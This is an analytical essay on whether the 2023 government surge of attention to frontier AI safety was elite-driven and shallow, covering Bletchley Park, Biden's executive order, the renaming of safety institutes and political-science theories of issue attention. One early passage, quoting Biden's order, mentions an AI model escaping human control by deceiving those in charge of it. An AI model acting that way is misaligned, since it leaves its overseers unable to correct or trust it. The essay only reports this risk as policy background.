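# Was the 2023 surge in government attention to frontier AI safety elite-driven and shallow?

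## What happened in 2023, and what faded afterwards?

Government attention to the dangers of the most advanced AI systems began to surge in March 2023, four months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It peaked that November, when the British government hosted an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park. Several governments followed up in 2024 with new testing bodies and a second summit. Much of that attention then faded. By the middle of 2025, a new American president had revoked his predecessor's order on AI, the French hosts of the third summit had left "safety" out of its title, and Britain and the United States had both removed the word from the names of their testing bodies.

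Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. A general-purpose model can write, program, translate and answer questions, while a narrow system might only read X-rays. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model in 2023, was a frontier model then but has long since been surpassed. According to Axios' *The great AI "pause" that wasn't*, OpenAI, Meta and regulators used the term to distinguish the largest and potentially riskiest models from less capable ones. The governments at Bletchley Park used a slightly wider definition. *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), published by the UK government, also includes narrow systems whose harmful capabilities match those of the leading general-purpose models.

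Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or the collapse of services that a whole society depends on. An unfair loan decision is a harm from AI, but not a catastrophic one. President Biden's order of October 2023, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), gave three examples of dangers from powerful models. A model might make it much easier for non-experts to build chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It might also find and exploit software flaws automatically across many targets, or escape human control by deceiving the people in charge of it. Some scientists went further and warned of human extinction.

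An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced models and studies their risks, usually without power to regulate. A British minister told the UK Parliament that the first one would build the state's own capacity for safety testing and research. Giulia Torchio, a policy analyst at a Brussels think tank, writes in *The Paris Summit* (2025) that the institutes evaluate models, do research and advise governments on regulation, but are "not strictly able to regulate". An institute without that power can tell a company that its model is dangerous, but cannot order the company to keep it off the market.

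### From ChatGPT to Bletchley Park

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and the more capable GPT-4 in March 2023. On 22 March the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on risks from powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). The signatories asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. More than a thousand people signed in the first wave, including Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak.

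The laboratories carried on. Six months later Anthony Aguirre, who had organised the letter, told Axios that the coming British summit was now the best hope of slowing development, a much smaller goal than the halt he had asked for in March. Reid Hoffman, co-founder of the AI company Inflection, thought the letter had damaged its authors' credibility with the developers they needed to persuade. Even so, the subject had reached governments, and in May Biden and Vice President Harris called in the chief executives of Google, Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

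On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, published a much shorter text, a 22-word sentence placing the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. More than 350 executives, researchers and engineers signed it (Roose, 2023, *A.I. Poses ‘Risk of Extinction,’ Industry Leaders Warn*). They included Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists alive, and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic (Center for AI Safety, 2023, *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*). Meta's leaders did not sign. The statement did not call for any specific action, which probably made it easier for people who were building the systems to sign.

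On 21 July, the White House obtained more concrete commitments from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The companies promised to test their systems before release, protect model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) against theft, and report publicly on their systems' capabilities and limits. These public commitments were voluntary, and no court or regulator could enforce them as such. According to the White House's *Voluntary Commitments from Leading Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), American officials had already discussed them with twenty other governments. The officials presented the commitments as a step towards an executive order and legislation.

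Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, held nine closed "AI Insight Forums" between September and December 2023 in place of the usual committee hearings. Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and Bill Gates came to the first, on 13 September (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023, *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours*). By Schumer's count, more than 60 of the 100 senators attended the morning session, and Axios (2023) reported that senators left talking about an urgent need to legislate.

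The forum closest to frontier AI risk drew far fewer senators than the September session. On 6 December Schumer opened the eighth session, on "doomsday scenarios", by asking seventeen guests for their "p(doom)", the probability they put on AI ending in disaster. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists only two senators who attended any part of it, besides the four who hosted the series. The comparison is a little unfair because the September session had celebrities and novelty to attract senators, but attendance in September was still a poor guide to how many would come to a session on catastrophic risk.

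Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October. An executive order is an instruction from the president to federal agencies. A president can issue one without a vote in Congress, and the next president can cancel it the same way. Biden's order covered topics from weapons risks to discrimination, jobs and privacy.

Two days later the summit opened at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration that frontier models carried "potential for serious, even catastrophic, harm". Rishi Sunak, the British prime minister, had announced the world's first AI safety institute the week before. According to the UK government's *Countries agree to safe and responsible development of frontier AI* (2023), the participants also agreed that South Korea would co-host a small virtual summit within six months and that France would host a full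 one a year later. A spokesperson for the French presidency said France was ready for a "long-term collective effort" to understand the risks of frontier models.

Governments continued to follow through into 2024. At the Seoul summit in May, ten countries and the EU pledged to set up safety institutes and link them in a network. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, France and Canada went on to launch theirs. Torchio notes that public interest was already declining by then.

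### The retreat

Donald Trump revoked Biden's order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The White House's *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025) cancelled it along with 77 other orders and memoranda. Trump's stated reasons in the document concern diversity programmes, the border, climate policy and inflation. AI appears only in the titles of the cancelled orders. It is hard to tell from the document alone whether the new administration objected to AI safety policy or was simply undoing its predecessor's work.

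Three weeks later, Vice President JD Vance removed most of the doubt at the third summit, which France held in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025 and called the AI Action Summit. He told the leaders there that his subject was opportunity and that safety had been the theme of an earlier conference (Roll Call, *JD Vance Addresses the AI Action Summit in Paris*, 2025). He warned that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry as it was taking off. He also said that nobody would win the AI future by "hand-wringing about safety", a line The Spectator put at the top of its report, *JD Vance's full speech on AI and the EU*.

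France, the summit's host, had changed its emphasis too. Emmanuel Macron, who was already president when France promised its long-term effort in 2023, announced €109 billion of private investment in AI infrastructure on the eve of the summit. He then told his audience that Europe would simplify its rules and had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world", as quoted in DFRLab's *AI Summit emphasizes innovation and competition over trust and safety* (2025). The closing statement, published in full by the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), has one short paragraph on safety. In it the signatories commend the Bletchley and Seoul summits, note the voluntary commitments made there, and then turn to information integrity and transparency. The statement does not mention extinction or catastrophe, although an international panel under Bengio had just finished the scientific report on AI risks that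 the Bletchley summit had initiated.

Jess Whittlestone, an adviser at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank on extreme risks, writes in *Doing AI safety policy when governments aren't interested* that the change of title is perhaps the best illustration of how interest had "waxed and waned dramatically". The list of signatures on the Paris statement is a worse illustration, because governments could decline to sign for opposite reasons. Fifty-eight countries, the EU and the African Union Commission signed, but the United States and Britain did not. The American refusal can roughly be read as a rejection of safety, since Torchio reports that the delegation objected to any mention of existential risk, as well as to passages on the environment and the United Nations. The British government, however, cited concerns about national security and "global governance", according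 to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*. The Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter, urged countries not to sign because it found the text vague and unambitious, as CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* records.

Attention to frontier AI risk fell steeply between the two summits, but from a lower point than DFRLab, a research group at the Atlantic Council, suggested when it wrote that AI policymaking had until recently focused "almost exclusively on safety". The governments at Bletchley Park opened their declaration with AI's "enormous global opportunities" and also addressed bias, privacy and development, and Biden listed innovation among his order's eight principles.

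The institutes changed their names next. On 14 February 2025, three days after the Paris summit closed, the British technology secretary Peter Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. In the UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, he said that its work "won't change". He also gave it a new team on criminal misuse and ruled out bias and freedom of speech as subjects. Its work still centred on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, so people worried mainly about catastrophic risk lost little, whatever effect the new name had on the mood.

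The American change came with more hostility. On 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, announced that the US AI Safety Institute would become the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* (2025), he complained of "censorship and regulations" imposed "under the guise of national security". He also gave the centre the job of resisting burdensome foreign rules on American technology, but kept its voluntary testing agreements with developers and its evaluations of cyber, biological and chemical dangers.

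Observers disagreed about how much had changed. Carvao (2025), in an opinion piece, saw a turn from long-term risk and public accountability towards speed and global competitiveness. MacKenzie, writing for an American advocacy group in *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, saw the same core mission under a new name. Lutnick's list of tasks partly supports both views. Staffing, funding and access to unreleased models would be better evidence of how much changed than the name is.

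### The explanation under examination

One explanation of the retreat is that little real support was lost, because the surge had been elite-driven. On this view, a small number of executives, advisers, donors, scientists and office-holders started and sustained it without pressure from voters or mass organisations. That made the surge shallow, so once those people had moved on, their successors could undo most of its results with almost no harm to themselves. Rival explanations attribute the retreat to a change of government, industry pressure, mistakes by the advocates of safety rules, or the fact that the harms those advocates predicted had not occurred.

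Attention rose again during 2026. As late as March, Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argued that rapid progress towards global rules might be possible only in a crisis. By 22 September, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission were calling for mandatory testing of frontier AI and a possible international oversight body (Stanciuc, 2026, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*). In October, the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that Trump had created, met for the first time and commissioned a report on cybersecurity, biosecurity and the control of models (Hashim and Irwin, 2026, *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground*). The British government was again presenting itself as a world leader on the subject, though *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) found it struggling to agree on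 how far rules should go. We therefore need to ask both why attention fell after 2023 and whether anything left over from that year helped to bring it back.

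## What would show that a surge of attention was elite-driven or shallow?

Anton Leicht, a policy specialist at the AI think tank KIRA, made much of the case that the surge had little support behind it. His *AI Safety Policy Can't Go On Like This*, published six days after the Paris summit closed, attributes the successes of 2023 to first impressions. Politicians wanted to learn about AI quickly and admitted that they knew little, so the experts who taught them could also warn them about its risks. His main example is Rishi Sunak, whose repeated meetings with prominent safety advocates led, in Leicht's telling, to the British institute and the Bletchley Park summit. Leicht argues that by 2025 politicians knew more about AI but overestimated their knowledge, so far fewer of them wanted experts to teach them.

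Advocates then needed another way to make politicians care, and Leicht thought the obvious ones were all failing. Voters told pollsters that they favoured safety rules but didn't mention the subject when they ranked their concerns. Neither American party had adopted it. No notable Democrat campaigned on Biden's AI policy, and few protested when Vance disowned safety in Paris. The issue was linked closely enough to Democrats to invite Republican retaliation, but Democrats weren't committed enough to pass safety rules if they won a future majority. The remaining option was "Secret Congress", a nickname for quiet bipartisan lawmaking on subjects voters are not watching. It works only for cheap measures, and safety rules cost money, clashed with deregulation and looked risky in a race with China.

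Much AI safety work grew out of effective altruism, a philanthropic movement. Leicht traces the weakness to its early decision to be an "elite movement" with little to offer the general public. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* attributes the secrecy partly to a fear among people in the field that public attention might set off a race to build the systems they were afraid of.

The economist Tyler Cowen announced the decline nine months before Leicht did. In Marginal Revolution's *The death of the AI safety movement?*, which excerpts his May 2024 Bloomberg column, Cowen wrote that the movement had probably peaked with the pause letter of March 2023, eight months before Bletchley Park. He pointed to new guidance from Schumer's working group, which stressed research funding and America's lead over China, and to the major upgrades that the big AI companies had released that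 spring. But Cowen was describing an intellectual movement, and he expected safety work to continue "under many guises", so a government institute that kept testing models would be consistent with his claim. He also called the hundreds of AI bills pending in American states the biggest current obstacle to AI development, so he did not think that politicians had lost interest in regulating it.

Siméon Campos and Chloé Touzet, in RUSI's *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter* (2025), agreed that Paris was a setback but pointed to what remained. They cited the first drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, Britain's continued investment in its institute and in the research agency ARIA, and Britain's refusal to sign the Paris statement, which they read as a possible defence of the "Bletchley legacy". That last reading is generous given the British government's stated reasons,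 and negotiators can still weaken a draft, so the continued investment is better evidence.

The founder of ML4Good, a programme that trains people for AI safety work, gave a more recent optimistic view in the 2026 post *Best practices already exist*. According to the post, 39 members of the US Congress (18 Republicans and 21 Democrats) had publicly discussed human-level AI or loss of control by the middle of that year, up from a handful in early 2023. About 150 of the programme's roughly 400 graduates worked in the field, some of them at the EU's AI Office and the British institute.

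One can also accept that a few people drove the surge but deny that it was shallow. Leicht came close to this position eleven weeks before his harsher essay. In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, Leicht (2024) judged most attempts to regulate to be failures or precarious gains, but called the safety institutes the main success of the period. They had gathered expertise, provoked little opposition at their founding and mostly stayed out of party conflict, and he expected their advice to carry weight when interest returned. He would have used the whole opportunity to build, fund and protect them. But by February 2025 he was warning advocates that fighting for the fullest enforcement of the remaining agreements and laws, including through the institutes, could damage their credibility more than the effort justified.

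### The argument in steps

The argument that little was lost can be written as four premises and a conclusion.

1. A few well-placed people started the surge and carried it.
2. No organised constituency stood behind them. That is, no groups with members, money or votes would punish a politician for dropping the issue.
3. Without such a constituency, the results of a surge last only while its sponsors hold power and stay interested.
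4. By early 2025 the sponsors had lost office or turned to other things.
5. Their successors could therefore undo the results at almost no cost, and the retreat destroyed little that would have lasted anyway.

We can test premise 1 by looking at who briefed the leaders, who paid for the briefings, and the order of events. If leaders acted first and public concern rose only after their speeches, then voters did not push them into it. For premise 2, the evidence is in polls, party platforms and the behaviour of membership groups. For premise 3, it is in laws, budgets, institutes and what happened after earlier technology scares. Premise 4 depends on elections and careers, and it is only partly true. Sunak and Biden had left office, but Yoshua Bengio was still chairing the international scientific report, and the companies whose heads had signed the extinction statement were bigger than ever.

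Premises 1 and 2 together imply that the surge was elite-driven, but not that it was shallow. Whether it was shallow depends on what it left behind, not on where it came from. To connect the two, the argument needs premise 3, a general claim about how governments work that could easily be false. Repealing a statute that no voter asked for still takes another majority, and civil servants hired by one minister can keep working for the next. A surge can also be shallow without being elite-driven, since millions of people can be alarmed for a summer without any law being passed.

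"Little real support" is also ambiguous. One prime minister's enthusiasm was enough to found the world's first AI safety institute, so AI safety lost a good deal of support in Britain when Sunak lost interest or left office, even if hardly any voters changed their minds. The conclusion is more plausible if "support" means only the kind that outlasts a particular leader.

A surge that leaves only shallow support can still leave strong opposition, so advocates might have ended up worse off than before. Leicht wrote in a 2024 essay that the fight over SB 1047, a failed Californian bill on the safety of the largest models, left opponents who knew each other and which arguments to use, and who would therefore organise faster next time.

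### Why attention fades, and what stays

*Up and Down with Ecology* (Downs 1972) describes an "issue-attention cycle" with five stages. In the first, a bad condition exists and alarms some experts, but the public has not noticed it. In the second, dramatic events alarm the public, who are also confident that the government can fix the problem soon. In the third, people realize that a real solution would cost a great deal and take something away from those who benefit from the current situation. Interest declines in the fourth stage, as some people get discouraged, some feel threatened and avoid the subject, and others get bored. A newer problem is usually also competing for their attention. In the fifth, the issue sits in a "twilight realm", where interest occasionally returns in short bursts.

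Downs expected this cycle for problems that most people do not suffer from, that arise from arrangements benefiting a majority or a powerful minority, and that have stopped being exciting. Catastrophic AI risk in 2023 fits the first two conditions well, since no catastrophe had occurred and powerful companies gained from the AI race. The third fits less clearly, because human extinction is an exciting subject, although there was nothing for television to film. A bigger difficulty is that Downs was describing the public's attention. If most voters never became alarmed in 2023, then ministers, editors and executives went through the cycle largely on their own, including the stage of realizing what sacrifices addressing the risk would require.

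Downs's account of the last stage counts against premise 3. He wrote that the institutions and programmes people create at the height of interest "almost always persist" and often have some effect after the public has moved on. His example was the Office of Economic Opportunity, which the US government set up for its War on Poverty. That example now supports him less well, because Congress replaced the office in 1975 and abolished its successor in 1981, although Head Start, a preschool programme the office launched, outlived both.

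Peters and Hogwood's *In Search of the Issue-Attention Cycle* (1985) tested Downs more systematically by coding 2,071 changes to American federal organisations between 1933 and 1982. It distinguished three fates for a new body: maintenance, in which it carries on with the same task; termination, in which the government abolishes it without replacing it; and succession, in which a new body takes over a similar problem or clientele. Succession became common after the initial burst of new organisations. Among bodies concerned with commerce, it rose from 38% of changes in the 1930s to 76% in the 1940s. In five policy areas, organisational activity was on average 66% higher after the peak decade than before it.

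That average calls for some caution. Education is one of the five, but in the study's table it peaks in the 1970s, too late for the data to show what followed. Housing, which is not among the five, was about as active before its peak as after it. The count also includes changes by which one government undoes the work of another. Even so, the study suggests that outright disappearance is only one of several possibilities. The American institute's conversion into the Center for AI Standards and Innovation looks like a succession, and Britain's change of name is closer to maintenance.

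Kingdon (1984), in *Agendas, Alternatives and Public Policies*, argued that governments do so little while attention is high because three things have to coincide, and each follows its own timetable. People have to recognise a problem, specialists have to have a proposal ready, and the political climate has to be receptive. A policy window is the short period when all three line up, and most windows close without a change in policy. Kingdon built on the "garbage can" model of organisations, in which problems, solutions, people and occasions for deciding exist separately and combine unpredictably (Brookings, *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, 2026). Cairney and Zahariadis (2016) add that advocates may need to prepare solutions in advance, because attention often moves on before anyone can design one from scratch. Whittlestone similarly advises AI safety advocates to draft rules before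 any government wants them.

Kingdon also described partial alignments, and 2023 fits one of them rather well, in which politicians are willing and proposals exist, but people do not feel that a pressing problem is being solved. Leicht made much the same complaint in 2024, when he wrote that the policy window had opened before most of the truly harmful capabilities existed, so advocates were asking for rules on machines that nobody had built.

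Kingdon's policy windows close on popular causes as well as unpopular ones, and in Downs's issue-attention cycle, interest fades even when millions of people cared at the start. The fall in attention after Bletchley Park is therefore weak evidence that the surge was elite-driven, and by itself no evidence that it was shallow. What governments kept in place after attention fell is a much better guide.

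Jones and Baumgartner's *Agendas and Instability in American Politics* offers the strongest theoretical reason to expect something to last after a surge of attention. During a wave of enthusiasm, officials create institutions to pursue the new policy, often without serious opposition, and those institutions hold the policy in place after the enthusiasm has gone. The book calls this a "structure-induced equilibrium", meaning a stability that depends on the continued power of certain institutions. A chapter by True, Jones and Baumgartner in *Essays on Policy Dynamics* (2006) gives American crime policy as an example. In the late 1960s press coverage, congressional hearings and the share of Americans who called crime the country's main problem all rose together. Congress passed a major crime law in 1968, and federal spending on crime and justice doubled in real terms between 1969 and 1972. The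 researchers could not tell whether press coverage, hearings or public concern had driven the others, which is a reason for caution about inferring causes from the order of events in 2023.

The institutions in this theory depend on a favorable public image tied to a value that nobody opposes, such as progress or patriotism, and they lose power when that image worsens. Baumgartner and Jones (1991), in *The Politics of Disequilibrium*, cite nuclear power, which Americans in 1955 expected to be almost free and two decades later thought dangerous. On this reasoning, replacing "safety" with "security" might help an institute survive, because few politicians want to be against security. Leicht disagrees, because he thinks officials will see through a new label unless the agenda changes too. Applying the theory to AI also calls for care because Jones and Baumgartner had in mind institutions that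 control policy in their field, whereas a safety institute usually cannot give a company an order.

Patashnik gives less weight to the mere existence of an institution. *Reforms at Risk* examines why some American reforms last while others erode, with cases that include airline deregulation, farm subsidies and emissions trading. The lasting reforms broke up the interest groups' previous control of the policy and created positive feedback. A firm that has reorganised its business around a reform, for instance, has a reason to defend it. In *Policy Analysis and Political Sustainability*, Patashnik and Weaver (2020) urge analysts to consider whether a measure will reinforce or undermine its own support before it passes.

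Rules against future AI catastrophes may be self-undermining. Leicht observed in 2024 that they impose paperwork on companies immediately but don't noticeably improve anyone's life in the near term. An institute burdens companies less, and developers may even find its tests useful. The same surge could therefore have left fairly durable institutes and fragile regulation. So premise 3 seems too strong if Downs and Baumgartner and Jones are right, and roughly right if Patashnik is, except where a measure has created its own defenders.

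### Eight indicators

These theories suggest the eight indicators below. The first three concern the constituency in premise 2, and the other five concern what remained after the surge.

| Indicator | Reading if the surge was shallow | Reading if it was durable |
|---|---|---|
| Unprompted salience | Almost nobody names AI when asked, without a list, for the country's main problems | A steady share of voters names it, even when it is out of the news |
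| Party platforms | Parties omit frontier risk, or drop it with the leader who cared | A party campaigns on it under more than one leader |
| Organised defenders | Experts object to a reversal, and no politician suffers for it | Groups with members or election money punish politicians who retreat |
| Enacted text | Speeches, declarations and company promises | Laws with duties and penalties |
| Cost of reversal | One office-holder's signature | A new majority in the legislature, or withdrawal from a treaty |
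| Budget lines | A single grant from a leader's discretionary money | Recurring money that legislators renew |
| Retained staff | Specialists leave with their sponsor | Specialists stay, or managers replace them with equals |
| Change of government | The next government closes or empties the body | A hostile government keeps both the body and its main tasks |

Leicht relies heavily on how often people name an issue unprompted, which can understate support. *Environment an enduring concern*, a Resources for the Future review of a decade of American polling, found that pollution had largely disappeared from open-ended answers about the biggest problems, although support for environmental protection had held up. High salience can also mislead, since a voter who names AI may be thinking of jobs or a nearby data centre. In *Seductive Salience* (2026), Leicht argued that "AI politics will be about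 politics, not AI", and doubted that getting a famous senator to talk about AI safety should count as a win.

Putting a policy in a party's platform can give it a good chance of passing when that party wins, but can also give the other party a reason to cancel it afterwards. A measure that neither party claims may therefore last longer, provided it is cheap.

Counts of supporters are easily inflated. In *The current bottleneck is political will, not research*, the founder of ML4Good sorts politicians by how much they would do. He counts roughly three champions who would push for AI safety even at some sacrifice, compared with 40 members of Congress who have talked about the dangers. The同 post also says that the second number doubles about every five and a half months. This can only describe a recent stretch, because at that rate a single member in early 2023 would have become more than a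 hundred by mid-2026. Counting everyone who is angry about AI has a similar flaw. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* describes little cohesion between striking Hollywood writers, neighbours of a planned data centre and researchers who worry about superintelligence. Any of these groups might accept a deal that left frontier models alone.

Enacted laws and the difficulty of reversing them are firmer evidence, because anyone can read a statute and find out what repeal would require. But a policy that is hard to reverse legally may not be hard to reverse politically, and vice versa. A government can keep a law without enforcing it, and it may hesitate to close a popular testing body that no law protects. If officials had drafted a law before ChatGPT appeared, its survival is weak evidence about the surge.

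Budgets can be a misleading measure of government attention. Peters and Hogwood warned that spending can rise through inertia, without any politician taking an interest, and preferred to count organisations. They admitted that counting organisations can mislead too, because governments sometimes reorganise without changing the work, and the US Army Corps of Engineers greatly changed its approach to the environment with hardly any change in structure. An AI institute could likewise keep its budget and staff but move them from loss of control to ordinary cybercrime. Staff lists should therefore record what each person now works on. A specialist who leaves for a regulator may also do more for the institute's original purpose than one who stays.

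Surviving a change of government is the most demanding of the eight tests, but only if the new government disliked the policy. Leicht noted in 2024 that Labour was mostly upholding the Conservatives' safety commitments in Britain. Labour did not object to those commitments, so this was a mild test, whereas Trump's return to office was a severe one.

The date of each reading also matters. Attention rose again in 2026, so legislators who increase an institute's budget that autumn may be reacting to new fears unrelated to Bletchley Park. The most informative readings come from 2025, when interest was lowest and governments could most easily drop their commitments.

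## How did the issue reach heads of government in 2023?

### The British route

The best-documented case of the issue reaching a head of government involves Matt Clifford, a British venture capitalist who became chair of the research agency ARIA in 2022. That summer, Reid Hoffman, who then sat on OpenAI's board, showed Clifford an early version of ChatGPT after a meeting. Clifford asked whether Hoffman had shown it to any governments, and he had not. According to *Matt Clifford* (Clarke, 2025), Clifford then used his ARIA contacts to bring together OpenAI's Sam Altman and Rishi Sunak, who soon became prime minister.

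Sunak's private meeting with the head of the company building the technology had little immediate effect. The technology impressed him, but Clarke's sources say that he didn't see its implications and that the worldwide reaction to ChatGPT's public release in November caught him off guard. The government started to rely on Clifford only after that.

In April 2023 the government set up the Foundation Model Taskforce, later renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, with an initial £100 million. According to a 2024 TIME profile, Clifford helped design it on the model of the unit that had obtained Britain's COVID-19 vaccines.

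On 24 May Sunak met Altman, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic in Downing Street. Two people with knowledge of the meeting described it for TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025). The conversation began with the British economy, until Sunak surprised his visitors by asking about the risks. He invited them to a summit in November and got each of them to promise to let the taskforce test their models before release. The participants' joint statement, published in the UK Government's *PM meeting with leading CEOs in AI* (2023), listed risks from disinformation to "existential threats". Silicon UK's *Downing Street Acknowledges 'Existential' Risk Of AI* noted that Sunak had never publicly acknowledged such a threat before.

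TIME's informants remembered Sunak asking why the three men had signed a declaration that compared AI to pandemics and nuclear war. But the Center for AI Safety did not publish its extinction statement until 30 May, six days after the meeting. Sunak may have seen it early, since the organisers must have collected signatures beforehand, or the informants may have merged two memories. A law scholar wrote on the blog Inforrm that claims of an existential threat "seem to have jolted" Sunak into action, and ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) described policymakers as "in a state of panic" when he announced the summit in June. But the statement's publication cannot have started British policy, because the taskforce already had its funding and the executives had already been invited by 30 May.

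The statement did give Sunak something to cite. At a London technology conference in June, he told the audience that "the very pioneers of AI are warning us". He also wanted to raise Britain's standing in science and technology. The UK Government's *PM meeting with Sundar Pichai* (2023) records that, two days after the Downing Street meeting, he had discussed growth and Britain's future as a "science and technology superpower" with Google's chief executive. Bloomberg's *Rishi Sunak Finds US Reluctant to Give Ground on AI Safety* (2023) described the summit as an effort to put Britain at the forefront of work on AI risk.

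Sunak gave the work to very few people. In June he made Ian Hogarth chair of the taskforce. Hogarth, a technology investor, had published an essay in April calling for a slowdown in the race to "God-like AI". He would have "delegated authority", according to the UK Government's *Tech entrepreneur Ian Hogarth to lead UK’s AI Foundation Model Taskforce*, and BusinessCloud reported that he would answer directly to the prime minister. The Tony Blair Institute, the former prime minister's think tank, urged the government to adopt the same reporting line and to dissolve the AI Council, an existing advisory group. In August the government chose Clifford and the former diplomat Jonathan Black to prepare the summit, according to Reuters' *Britain appoints tech expert, diplomat to spearhead its AI summit* (2023). It also dismissed eight independent experts who had advised it on the public sector's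 use of algorithms, as The Record's *British government quietly sacks entire board of independent AI advisers* revealed. Their departure left fewer outsiders to argue for other priorities, though they had not worked mainly on frontier models.

The British decision therefore depended on perhaps half a dozen people: Sunak, Clifford, Hogarth and the three executives whose models the taskforce needed. Officials did much of the work, but Sunak was probably the only one who was irreplaceable. Another prime minister could have heard the same briefings and done nothing, as Sunak had in 2022. The Institute for Government's *Rishi Sunak’s AI summit gamble paid off* treated the summit as his personal bet.

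The people in this circle also had close ties to one another. Clifford lists Hoffman and Hassabis among the backers of his investment company. According to the AI Security Institute, which grew out of the taskforce, Hogarth is still its chair and its director, Henry de Zoete, is a former AI adviser to the prime minister. Its vice-chair, Jade Leung, led OpenAI's governance team before advising a prime minister.

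Participants have since defended the decision mainly by arguing that governments needed the capacity. Clifford told TIME in 2024 that governments had protocols for talking to each other but, until 2023, none for talking to OpenAI and Anthropic. Leung told TIME that decisions about the technology need a body "genuinely representing people", and that only governments can legitimately provide one. This defence supports acting on the public's behalf, which officials can do whether or not the public has asked them to.

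### Washington and the open letters

In Washington, the issue reached more senior officials at once. On 4 May 2023, Vice President Harris and nine other senior officials met Altman, Amodei, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Sundar Pichai of Google, and President Biden dropped in. The officials included the commerce secretary, the national security adviser and Biden's chief of staff. In its account of the meeting, the White House (2023) listed risks to safety, security, civil rights, privacy, jobs and democratic values, but did not mention extinction. It also referred the companies to its Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, issued in October 2022, before ChatGPT's release. Biden's staff already had an AI policy, mostly about discrimination and privacy, and could add frontier risks to it.

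On 16 May Altman testified before a Senate judiciary subcommittee. He proposed a federal agency that would license the most capable models and could revoke the licences of developers that broke safety standards. Senators were used to technology executives who resisted regulation, and Dick Durbin remarked that he couldn't recall large companies pleading for it. Eight days later Altman was in Downing Street, and he and Amodei had by then briefed the leadership of the US and British governments within three weeks.

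The two open letters came from rather different coalitions. Aguirre and the physicist Max Tegmark led the campaign for a pause, while three of the executives whose work they wanted to halt signed the extinction statement. Axios credited the pause letter with making it normal to express deep fears about AI, and listed the White House's approach to the companies among its effects. The timing is consistent with this, since the letter came six weeks before the White House meeting. But GPT-4 had come out only eight days before the letter, so it is hard to separate their effects.

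### Did events drive the surge?

In *The UK AI Safety Summit Opened a New Chapter in AI Diplomacy*, Cuéllar (2023) described the Bletchley Park delegates as "driven to action by the rapid advancements in AI". The timing supports this rival account. Sunak made no policy after a private demonstration in 2022, but he set up a taskforce within five months of ChatGPT's release and about six weeks after GPT-4's. Governments that had no one like Clifford also reacted. The Downing Street statement referred to an agreement among the G7 that AI safety needed international work.

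Public worry explains the timing less well, because many people were already uneasy about AI before ChatGPT, yet leaders did not act until the spring of 2023. Axios reported that voters began repeatedly expressing concern to pollsters after the pause letter, which suggests that the campaign caused some of their worry.

Events also do not explain why governments chose these risks in particular. ChatGPT gave ministers obvious reasons to think about cheating in schools, copyright, jobs and false news. Human extinction was a less obvious concern, since the chatbot still invented references, and somebody had to persuade ministers that AI might cause it.

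Sweden is a rough comparison, because Swedes got ChatGPT at the same time as the British. In *Setting the AI Agenda*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2024) searched the opinion pages of leading Swedish newspapers from January 2000 to October 2023. They found 318 articles that mentioned AI, of which 74 were really about it. Three academics, from economics, computer science and political science, divided up the 74 articles and sorted them by whether the core argument concerned a concrete, near-term risk, a hypothetical or existential risk, or no risk. Academics wrote 31 of the articles, people in companies 15, politicians 14 and NGOs 10. Academics and people in companies wrote the other four together.

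The number of articles in the Swedish debate rose sharply after ChatGPT, but most of the increase in articles about risk concerned near-term problems such as bias. Only 11 of the 74 articles argued about long-term risk, and no politician or NGO wrote any of them. Few academics made the long-term case. None were computer scientists, and one mathematician wrote all four articles credited to mathematics. Bruinsma and colleagues conclude that an academic elite outside party politics led the debate.

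The study is small, and its counts don't quite match, since it attributes 14 articles to politicians but sorts only 12 of them into risk categories. It also reports no test of whether two readers would have classified the same article alike. More importantly, opinion pages show who wants to write and whom editors will print, and would not reveal influence like Clifford's. Swedish politicians also had less reason to start their own campaign, because the EU was already negotiating an AI law. Still, ChatGPT alone did not turn Swedish politicians' attention to extinction risk, which fits the view that advisers had much to do with Sunak's choice of subject.

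Earlier research, reviewed by Bruinsma and colleagues, gives some reason to expect elites to lead on technical subjects. Holmberg found that Swedish voters followed their party representatives on computers and robotics in the 1980s and 1990s, rather than the reverse. In Britain, Langer and Gruber found that national newspapers and broadcasters tend to lead the conversation, with politicians and editors influencing each other. Xian and colleagues, who studied English-language news about generative AI, found that coverage jumped around both technical breakthroughs and policy debates. Heavy press coverage in 2023 is therefore poor evidence of what started the surge, because governments were producing some of the news.

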